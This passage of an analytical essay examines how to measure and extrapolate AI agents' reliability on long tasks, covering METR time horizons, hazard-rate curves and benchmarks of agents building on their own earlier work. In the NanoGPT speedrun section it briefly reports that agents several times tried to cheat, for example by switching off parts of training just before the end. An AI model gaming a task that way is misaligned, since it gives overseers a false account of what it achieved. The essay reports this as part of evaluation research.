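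On the realism of the tasks, Witkin mostly quotes METR, which listed five ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work:

- A computer can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.
- No task involves other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually changes only when the agent acts on it.

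The shop differs from the suite in all of these ways. Rivals change their prices while the agent is still working out its own, and one bad order can use up the cash for the month. A software project that several people keep changing for months differs from the suite in most of these ways too.

METR scored its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" to try to measure the effect of such differences. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is out of date. The messier tasks may also have been longer, which could explain part of the shortfall. The result is still evidence that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what the same agent can do on untidy ones.

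Witkin goes further and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether agents will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, because agents that complete longer tasks in the suite could still be getting better at real work, even if the number of hours doesn't carry over to that work. Checking this requires a different measure or data from actual jobs.

### Counting money instead of hours

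METR has proposed an alternative, the expenditure horizon, which doesn't require creating ever-longer tasks. It compares how much improvement people and an agent each achieve on one open-ended problem for a given amount of money. Agents usually make cheap gains early and then slow down. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up with the agent, beyond which they achieve more for the same money.

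METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 recorded steps. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates to calculate that people need roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail, to make training 1% faster. That comes to about $2,500 at $150 an hour, with some rounding.

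The agents started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and their own operating costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates has gone into the contest. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Several times, agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

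This measure is useful to a principal because it shows how much the agent achieved as well as whether it passed, and it includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out. The shop owner could similarly ask how much she would have to pay a human manager to get the same increase in profit.

But she would have trouble answering it. In the speedrun, anybody can check an improvement by retraining the model, which takes about two minutes, whereas a better way of treating customers may not affect profits until next winter. The result also depends on a very uncertain estimate of human costs in a single contest. METR did not test the newest models or teams of people and agents, and its earlier research found that such teams sometimes did worse than people alone.

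### What agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI estimated October success rates of 46% on its own staff's research tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% on those that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Those are large gains in seven months, and they are some evidence that progress on benchmarks has at least some bearing on real work. But the October rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. If the best agents complete week-long tasks about half the time, they should rarely fail on tasks that take a few hours.

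In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon, he gets about nine minutes. He compares these with the 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He finds the predictions 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies predicted horizons of around nine and six hours. Neither prediction is a METR measurement, and the longest 80% horizon that Naam reads from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the gap could therefore come from errors in the predictions.

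A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures gives a similar answer. If we assume that each task takes the geometric mean of its band's limits (about 2.8 or 5.7 hours), we can draw a logistic curve through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for faulty requests and tools. The 80% values could also easily be wrong, because they are extrapolated from much longer tasks of two to eight hours. Still, the table suggests that the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 (METR's latest doubling time would give 3.8), while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam makes the same point about the 80% horizon from June to October. If this is right, OpenAI's agents now finish many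 more long tasks but have not become much more dependable on short ones.

An hour at OpenAI may not equal an hour in METR's suite, partly because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task. Naam reports that a specialist could be up to ten times faster, and OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own systems. If the company's estimates reflect how quickly they work, a one-hour task there could take METR's engineers ten hours. A full tenfold difference would explain most of the discrepancy but leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

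Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and the tools an agent depends on can break. METR removes tasks with such faults from its suite when it finds them, but in a company they count as failures. Adjusting for this difference didn't change Naam's overall conclusion. A principal might not want the adjustment, since her own requests will sometimes be ambiguous.

An agent's average success rate also depends heavily on which tasks people give it. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models (model serving). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An agent that did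 equal numbers of monitoring and model-serving jobs would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of the total, its average would rise to about 65% with no change in ability.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI warned of this problem, saying that staff may have changed what they asked agents to do as models improved. The error could go in either direction. Researchers who had come to trust the agents might give them harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Or they might learn which jobs agents are good at and stop assigning the others, which would exaggerate it. The shop owner could have the same problem if she gave the agent only the decisions she expected it to get right.

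An agent's success without help is also a poor measure of how useful it is to someone who can supervise it. TechRadar notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Yet when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff.

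## Can success on long tasks be predicted from success on shorter ones?

The longest tasks in METR's suite take a person about 30 hours, but the shop owner wants to know how an agent will perform over a year. To predict that from shorter tasks, she needs a rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers have proposed several since 2025, mostly by refitting METR's data.

### A half-life for agents

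The simplest rule comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, with the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of human time. Success then halves over each stretch of a fixed length, as with a radioactive isotope. That length is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% time horizon h:

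success rate = ½^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of two hours completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks, 6% of eight-hour tasks and about one in a million 40-hour tasks. It completes 80% of tasks that take 39 minutes, 90% of those that take 18 minutes, and 99% of those that take 1 minute 44 seconds. For any agent under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99% to 99.9% success, shortens the horizon by about another factor of ten.

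The rule also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under the rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15.

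Reliable work would then lag well behind the headline 50% horizons. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be just under two years.

People didn't fit the rule. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Another explanation he offered is that METR's testers differed in ability, and an average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one. In a footnote, he added that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

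### A hazard that falls

In a blog post in January, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as the task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success rate = ½^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's rule. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and was 0.37 for people. Each time the agent gets twice as far into a task, the hazard drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and by about a third if k is 0.37. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton suggested that larger models make fewer errors without getting better at recovering from them, but warned that the data were limited.

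Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that he was persuaded because k came out below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would produce that pattern, yet the model's k was similar to that of other models.

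The four curves in the table all have a 50% horizon of two hours. The last is the log-logistic curve that METR uses, with its steepness b set so that its slope at two hours matches that of the k = 0.6 Weibull.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Log-logistic, b = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| Success at 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 76% |
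| Success at 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 24% |
| Success at 40 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 12% | 8% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 28 seconds |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard means more success on long tasks but more failure on short ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. With k at 0.6, the agent completes 1.5% of 40-hour tasks, which is poor but thousands of times the rate under a constant hazard. It fails 4% of one-minute tasks, rather than 0.6%.

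The human value of k gives a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for anyone to read the task. So a Weibull curve can't be right for people at that extreme, even if it fits the middle of the data well.

### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

From one minute to eight hours, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and the log-logistic curve stay within four percentage points of each other. Real data don't separate them either. Hamilton found that seven language models fitted the Weibull better and seven fitted the log-logistic better. But in the table their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost five, and for the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20. (Hamilton's post gives a tenfold gap and then a hundredfold gap, but prints "99.9%" for both.)

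The gap arises because the two curves approach 100% at different rates as tasks get shorter. On short tasks, the failure rate is roughly proportional to tᵏ on a Weibull curve and to tᵇ on a log-logistic one. Going from 99% to 99.9% success means cutting failures tenfold. With the values in the table, that requires tasks 46 times shorter on the Weibull curve but only 16 times shorter on the log-logistic one. Each further tenfold cut in failures therefore widens the gap by a factor of nearly three.

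Testing could settle this, but it would take many tasks. On tasks of 28 seconds, the two curves in the table imply failure rates of 1% and 2.5%. Telling these apart would take roughly 500 independent tasks, more than twice as many as METR has across all lengths. Hamilton estimates that more than 10,000 tasks would be needed when failures are as rare as one in ten thousand. Very short tasks are also a different kind of work, so success on them may be weak evidence of how reliably an agent does longer ones.

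Language models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, which distorts the fitted curve. In its March note, METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results after changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised its estimate of success on long tasks.

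As one alternative, METR tried capping success at 99.5% at every task length, on the grounds that anybody occasionally botches a trivial task. An agent with such a cap has no 99.9% horizon. If the shop owner needs that much reliability, she can't get it by giving the agent smaller jobs, and would have to check its work. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible of the two, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". That seems right, so anyone who quotes one should say which curve it came from.

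### Easy tasks, hard tasks and an illusion

Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that none of these curves can show whether the hazard falls during a task, because the success rates at half an hour and at eight hours come from different tasks. Each curve therefore mixes changes within a task with differences between tasks.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each group.

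| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the next half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 20% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 4% |

The agent's chance of failing in the next half hour is always 4% on an easy task and always 50% on a hard one. Judged only by the averages, though, it appears to get safer as it goes along, because nearly all the successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks and the apparent hazard approaches the easy-task rate. A Weibull curve through the averages at half an hour and eight hours has a k of 0.53, which means the apparent hazard falls faster than Hamilton found for the best AI models. Zhao happened to get the same value from simulated data with a different mixture of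 constant hazards.

Zhao also shows that if difficulty can vary between tasks in any way, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and the fit excludes only a hazard that falls faster than a k of 0.6 implies.

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. If the agent has worked for two hours without failing on a job that could be of either type, the job is 93% likely to be an easy one, and the chance of failing in the next half hour is 7%. Two hours without a failure should therefore encourage the shop owner, whichever explanation is right.

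The difference matters when she extrapolates. In this example, the hazard can never drop below 4% per half hour, the rate for easy tasks, so success at 80 hours is only 0.05%, whereas the Weibull curve gives 0.9%. The difference also matters if she moves the agent to another shop. An agent that becomes more dependable once it has settled into a job may well do the same in the new shop, but if the old shop was just easy, the agent's success there is a poor guide to how it will do in the new one.

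### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice can separate the two explanations. In the example above, the agent completes an easy one-hour task twice in a row 84% of the time and a hard one 6% of the time, for an average of 45%. This exactly matches its success rate on a single run at two hours because, with a constant hazard, getting through one hour twice is as likely as getting through two hours once.

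The same reasoning works for other values of k. Suppose the chance of success on a task is ½^(Z(t/h)ᵏ), where Z is larger for harder tasks. The chance of succeeding twice in a row is the square of this. Squaring doubles the exponent, and so does making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. So the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings of task length, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

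| Hazard within a task | k | Two successes are as hard as one success on a task |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 3.2 times as long |
| Constant | 1 | twice as long |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times as long |

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. A clearly falling hazard would give a shift of more than one doubling, but no model's 95% confidence interval was entirely above one. The intervals for the five strongest models in the first version of the suite were all entirely below one. GPT-5's shift was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which corresponds to a k of about 3 and, taken at face value, a steeply rising hazard.

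Results on the larger version of the suite are less consistent. When Zhao used every pair of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below one. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human completion times, none of the ten did. Most of the suite's longest tasks have only estimated times. The apparent rise may therefore come from how METR assigned task lengths or from the mix of tasks left after the others are removed, and Zhao doesn't determine which.

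The shifts are small because an agent often gets the same result every time it tries a task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. A standard curve with independent runs would have produced about 60%. If every set were like this, two successes would be no harder than one, so the shift would be zero and k would be infinite. But a large k needn't mean that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, because the agent may just know how to do some tasks and not others.

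Reading k as a change in hazard during a task takes several assumptions:

- **Runs of the same task are independent.** If a server fault spoils a whole batch, its runs agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, which makes the hazard look as if it rises. Zhao therefore also compared runs from separate batches, but a fault that affected several batches would still cause trouble.
- **The mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.**
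- **Average success follows METR's log-logistic curve.**
- **A longer task behaves like a shorter one continued.** METR's two-hour tasks are not the opening quarters of its eight-hour tasks, so its data can't test this. Without it, a k above 1 means only that difficulty grows more than in proportion to human time.

Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, wrote the code and drafted the text, and reports having personally checked the results. Anyone can check the argument about mixtures by redoing the table of easy and hard tasks with a calculator. The reanalysis of METR's runs involves many more choices, so it deserves more caution.

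### Testing one task at several lengths

A more direct approach is to make the same kind of task longer and measure how the success rate changes. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models and four kinds of artificial task. In one, the agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight. A constant hazard would then give 75% at sixteen links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

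Mittal nonetheless found that constant-hazard decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed high until tasks reached a certain length and then collapsed, so a test using only shorter tasks would have missed the collapse.

Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, citing a fall in accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This fall doesn't show that the hazard rises, because a hazard rate counts only first failures, whereas these averages include agents that had already gone wrong and rarely recovered. Accuracy would fall in this way even if the chance of a first mistake stayed the same.

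The study is also limited by its old models and what seems to be a small sample. The success rates on the chain task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length. Its forecasts for longer benchmarks are hard to follow too. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a success rate of 42% at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. Averaging separate forecasts for strong and weak models could produce the higher figure, and this would be another case where a mixture looks like a slow decline.

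Longer tasks can also change which agent looks better. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues lengthened a set of tasks that agents perform in a simulated physical environment. At the shortest length, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 96% of the time and GPT-5-mini 93%. At the next length, Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell to 26% and GPT-5-mini's to 41%, and GPT-5-mini stayed ahead at the two lengths after that. The reversal may be partly luck, because there were only three repetitions and their results differed widely. Still, a three-point gap near the top of the scale clearly wasn't a sound basis for choosing between these agents for longer work.

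### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

An 80% horizon can mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random. Moss (2026) draws this distinction in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Suppose that, at some length, an agent completes average tasks 80% of the time, easier ones 97% and harder ones 35%. If the three kinds are equally common, its success rate on a random task is only 71%. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because a success rate can be at most 20 points above 80% but as many as 80 points below it.

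Moss estimated how much difficulty varies in METR's suite and found that the 80% horizon for an average task is about ten times as long as the one for a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes. Someone handing over a job of unknown difficulty needs the figure for a random task, so Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were far too long.

Thomas Kwa and Alexander Barry, who work on METR's statistics, disputed this in the comments. They argued that METR's figure is already close to the one for a random task, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the hard ones. Moss conceded that METR's method doesn't use tasks of average difficulty, but he didn't concede that it measures success on random ones. Barry's own model produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated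 human times as differences in difficulty, which would make the horizon for a random task too short.

Careful analyses of much the same data can produce 80% horizons that differ by a factor of ten or more. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read Moss's two estimates as about 110 minutes and five minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. The differences would be larger at 99%, where a few very hard tasks could account for nearly all the failures.

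Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with length. METR assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that it was almost flat from two minutes to 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did, at both 50% and 80% success. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian didn't test predictions at 99% success.

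### Inside the tested range and beyond it

Within the range of task lengths tested, the choice of curve matters less than the other sources of error. METR tried about a dozen curves on Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimates from the reasonable ones varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. For the strongest models, the three methods that Nguyen and Fithian compared gave almost the same fit. According to METR, which tasks happen to be in the suite adds uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction, and more for models near the top of the range.

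Errors in the human times add to this. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of researchers' guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest tasks in the suite probably rank as the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

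A principal can therefore use the curve to estimate an agent's average success on other tasks of the same kind, at lengths that the suite covers well and at success rates between roughly 20% and 80%. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of task. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software work. If the shop's agent has to click through suppliers' websites, its software horizon could be badly misleading even for a ten-minute job.

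Beyond the tested range, the prediction depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. A year's work of 2,000 hours, treated as one task that a single uncorrected failure would ruin, is 50 times that long. The agent's chance of success is less than one in a quadrillion with a constant hazard, about one in 1,400 on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and one in 27 on the log-logistic curve. In the earlier example, the Weibull and log-logistic curves stayed within four percentage points of each other from one minute to eight hours.

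None of the three deserves much confidence. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance to expect the pattern found up to 30 hours to hold for longer tasks. Difficulty could level off, as it does between two and 30 minutes, or climb steeply.

Unlike METR, the shop owner doesn't have to assume that a long task behaves like a continuation of a short one, because January is the first month of the year's work. If a vendor runs the agent in a hundred shops, she can compare the rate of first failures in the first week with the rate in the fourth. A falling rate could again mean that the difficult shops failed early, but running the agent several times in the same simulated shop would help distinguish that from real improvement. The estimate would still cover only hazards in the first month.

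## What goes wrong in long runs that short tests miss?

The risk of failure accumulates over a year even if the work never gets harder. But an agent's earlier work can also make its later work harder, and the shop owner will miss this if all her tests start with a tidy shop.

### Comparing a long run with its parts

Peng and colleagues propose a way to separate the two. The tester divides a long task into stages, starts the agent from a checkpoint before each one, and multiplies the success rates:

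expected success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qᵢ is the agent's chance of passing stage i when the earlier stages are already complete. The tester then has the agent do the whole task from start to finish, and calculates

horizon residual = ln(expected success ÷ observed success)

For the four repairs with an 80% success rate each, the expected rate of completing all four is 41%. If the agent finishes all four in 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. The agent would then succeed about a quarter as often as expected from its results on single repairs.

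If every step has the same success rate p, the predicted chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right then has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slow on single-step tests while the length of task that models can finish is growing quickly.

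Success can fall on longer tasks because there are more stages, because the stages are harder, or because of history effects, in which the agent's earlier actions make later stages harder. The product rule accounts for the number of stages, and also for their difficulty if the stages in the short tests are as hard as those in the long task. If they aren't, a residual can appear without any history effects, just as a business owner who predicts a whole year by treating every month like January will get a positive residual because Christmas is busier.

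A positive residual shows that full runs go worse than predicted, but it doesn't show why. A residual near zero means that the prediction was about right, although harm from the run's earlier history and the benefit of fixing mistakes could be cancelling each other out. A negative residual means that the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it learns about the project as it goes. If expected and observed success are both close to zero, the comparison reveals very little.

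The residual is also hard to measure precisely. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3 for the example above, meaning that full runs could be succeeding at anywhere from three-fifths to a tenth of the predicted rate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the full runs, because only five succeeded. More short tests would hardly reduce it.

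A tester who records where the full runs fail can split the residual by stage:

horizon residual = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the success rate at stage i among full runs that passed every earlier stage. In Peng and colleagues' example, the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The biggest shortfall appears at the third repair, but a careless edit during the first could have caused it.

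### When an agent inherits its own repairs

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all. Nearly every chain has three bugs, and the bugs in a chain involve overlapping code. They tested seven models under three conditions:

- Before each new bug, the testers replaced the agent's earlier fixes with the project's own correct ones. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs on average.
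- The agent's own fixes stayed in place, but it began each bug with a fresh conversation. The average fell to 36.5%.
- Both the fixes and the conversation carried over. The average was 36.9%.

The later bugs weren't harder in themselves, as GPT-5.5's results show:

| GPT-5.5 | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Its own earlier fixes, fresh conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

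Agents mostly caused later failures by changing too little. In a chain from the MONAI project, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. It later fixed another bug correctly, but a test failed because of the three files it had left unchanged. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single file, omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one.

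That raises a doubt about the tests. The agent in the MONAI chain did what the bug report asked, and the later test required more. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests depend on requirements that no one could infer from the earlier reports. They think these account for a small portion of failures, but don't give a figure. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewer disagreed with 32.4% of the verdicts from tests inherited from projects' code changes, compared with 1.4% for tests written by hand for the purpose. Some of the 22-point drop may therefore come from unfair tests. (The data also contain a small puzzle. Some scores for the two Claude models, such as 38.0%, are impossible with 304 bugs, so those models may have attempted a different number.)

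Of the 663 failures on second and third bugs in the simplest harness, 318 were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code. Chance must explain some of these, since an agent can fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they started from their own code. The horizon residual for whole chains is therefore only ln(20/17), or 0.16, even though success per bug fell by more than a third.

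The two results are compatible because an agent completes a chain only if it fixes every bug, and its performance drops mostly after it has missed one. GPT-5.5's averages imply that once it had missed an earlier bug, it fixed the third only about one time in ten. When testers had corrected its earlier work, it fixed the third bug at least three-quarters of the time, even in chains where it had missed an earlier one. If its own first two fixes both worked, it fixed the third more than half the time.

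A residual based on complete success can therefore miss most of what goes wrong. It is the right measure for an owner who would dismiss the agent after one serious mistake, but an owner who expects to accept a few should be more interested in how the agent performs after the first mistake.

The result also depends on how the tester combines the stages. Multiplying GPT-5.5's three average success rates from correct code gives an expected rate of 33%, but the model fixed every bug in only 24% of chains when starting from correct code. It achieved 23% from its own code, so the residual is 0.37 using the 33% figure and 0.04 using the 24% figure. Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying within each task before averaging, which favors the smaller residual.

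### Why the choice of checkpoint changes the answer

The measured loss from working continuously in a growing conversation depends on the comparison a tester chooses. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the loss is 22 points per bug when agents are compared against checkpoints with correct code. But performance is about the same (36.5% against 36.9%) when the checkpoints contain the agent's own flawed code and only the conversation is fresh. The first comparison measures the total effect of the agent's history, while the second measures what the old conversation adds once the flawed code is already there.

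In the shop, a September checkpoint could contain either accurate records or the records the agent would have kept itself. It could also contain either the full conversation or a short summary. Each combination gives a different expected success rate, and so a different residual.

Some benchmarks link tasks together but remove the agent's mistakes between them. *EvoArena* (2026) includes chains of software tasks in which later tasks build on earlier changes. After each task, however, it switches the project to the official version, so the agent has to adapt to a changing project but never has to work with its own bad code.

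Checkpoints can also be incompatible. An agent may solve the first stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the official starting point for the second. The separate success rates then describe stages that could never follow one another in a single run. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs. They advise testers to choose several sets in advance and to call a result robust only if all of them give the same sign.

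### Damage that builds up in the work itself

The damage has more time to accumulate in longer sequences of work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 milestones (substantial development tasks) from seven software projects. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the project's official code. When they had to keep building on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%.

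These scores combine the share of new tests that the agent gets to pass with a measure of how few old tests it breaks, so they aren't success rates and can't be used in the product rule. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passed all the new tests but broke 100 old ones would score only 26%, although more than 98% of the old tests would still pass. By the stricter standard of passing every test, the best agent completed 13.37% of milestones in continuous work.

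Agents added new features at a nearly steady rate throughout the sequence, but increasingly failed to keep the old ones working. A test that checks only the latest feature would show little decline.

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start from an empty folder and extend their own programs over several stages. One task is to write a code search tool that handles only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++ as well, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program can pass the first stage, but will have a lot to rewrite at the second.

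No agent passed every stage of any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages. If only the tests for the newest stage counted, it would have passed 28.1%. So in nearly half the stages where the new part worked, something from an earlier stage was broken.

The code also became harder to maintain. Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of a program's complexity in already complicated functions rose in 77% of runs. Telling agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline. Agents began each stage with a fresh conversation, so a long transcript can't be the cause. But some later stages may just have been harder, and the experiment didn't test agents starting those stages from clean code, so it doesn't show how many of the failures the messy code caused.

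The shop's records could deteriorate in the same way. An agent might answer every email well in January but save supplier agreements in so many places that it can't find them by autumn.

### Errors in the conversation

Sinha and colleagues tested how the conversation history alone affects a model's accuracy. They gave models a simple task of keeping track of a changing state and supplied all the knowledge and planning it required, so the models only had to carry out each step. They then varied the number of errors in the models' earlier answers, kept the format the same, and measured accuracy at the same later turn. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors.

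Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were less affected. This is the most direct evidence of a history effect, because the experimenters changed only the errors. The task was artificial, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real work.

Deleting the history may remove information the agent needs. Mittal compared models that saw the full history with models that saw only recent turns and a short record of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than the length of the text. But the shortened history may have left out information the models needed, so the result doesn't show that long histories are harmless.

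Summaries didn't help in *ChainSWE* either. When the agent worked from its own code instead of correct code, its success per bug fell by 33% in the harness that kept the full conversation and by 40% in the one that summarized it.

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, found an even larger difference on 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. No combination of model and harness completed more than 30% of them. In one harness, none of the 71 runs that summarized the conversation partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those that didn't. If both kinds of run had the same 8.9% chance of success, 71 straight failures would happen only about once in 750 times. But the summaries may not have caused the failures, because a harness summarizes when the conversation gets long, and conversations get long when an agent is stuck. Repetition, such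 as one agent making the same tool call 877 times in a row, also went with failure, and it too could be either a cause or a symptom.

### Do longer tasks change the ranking?

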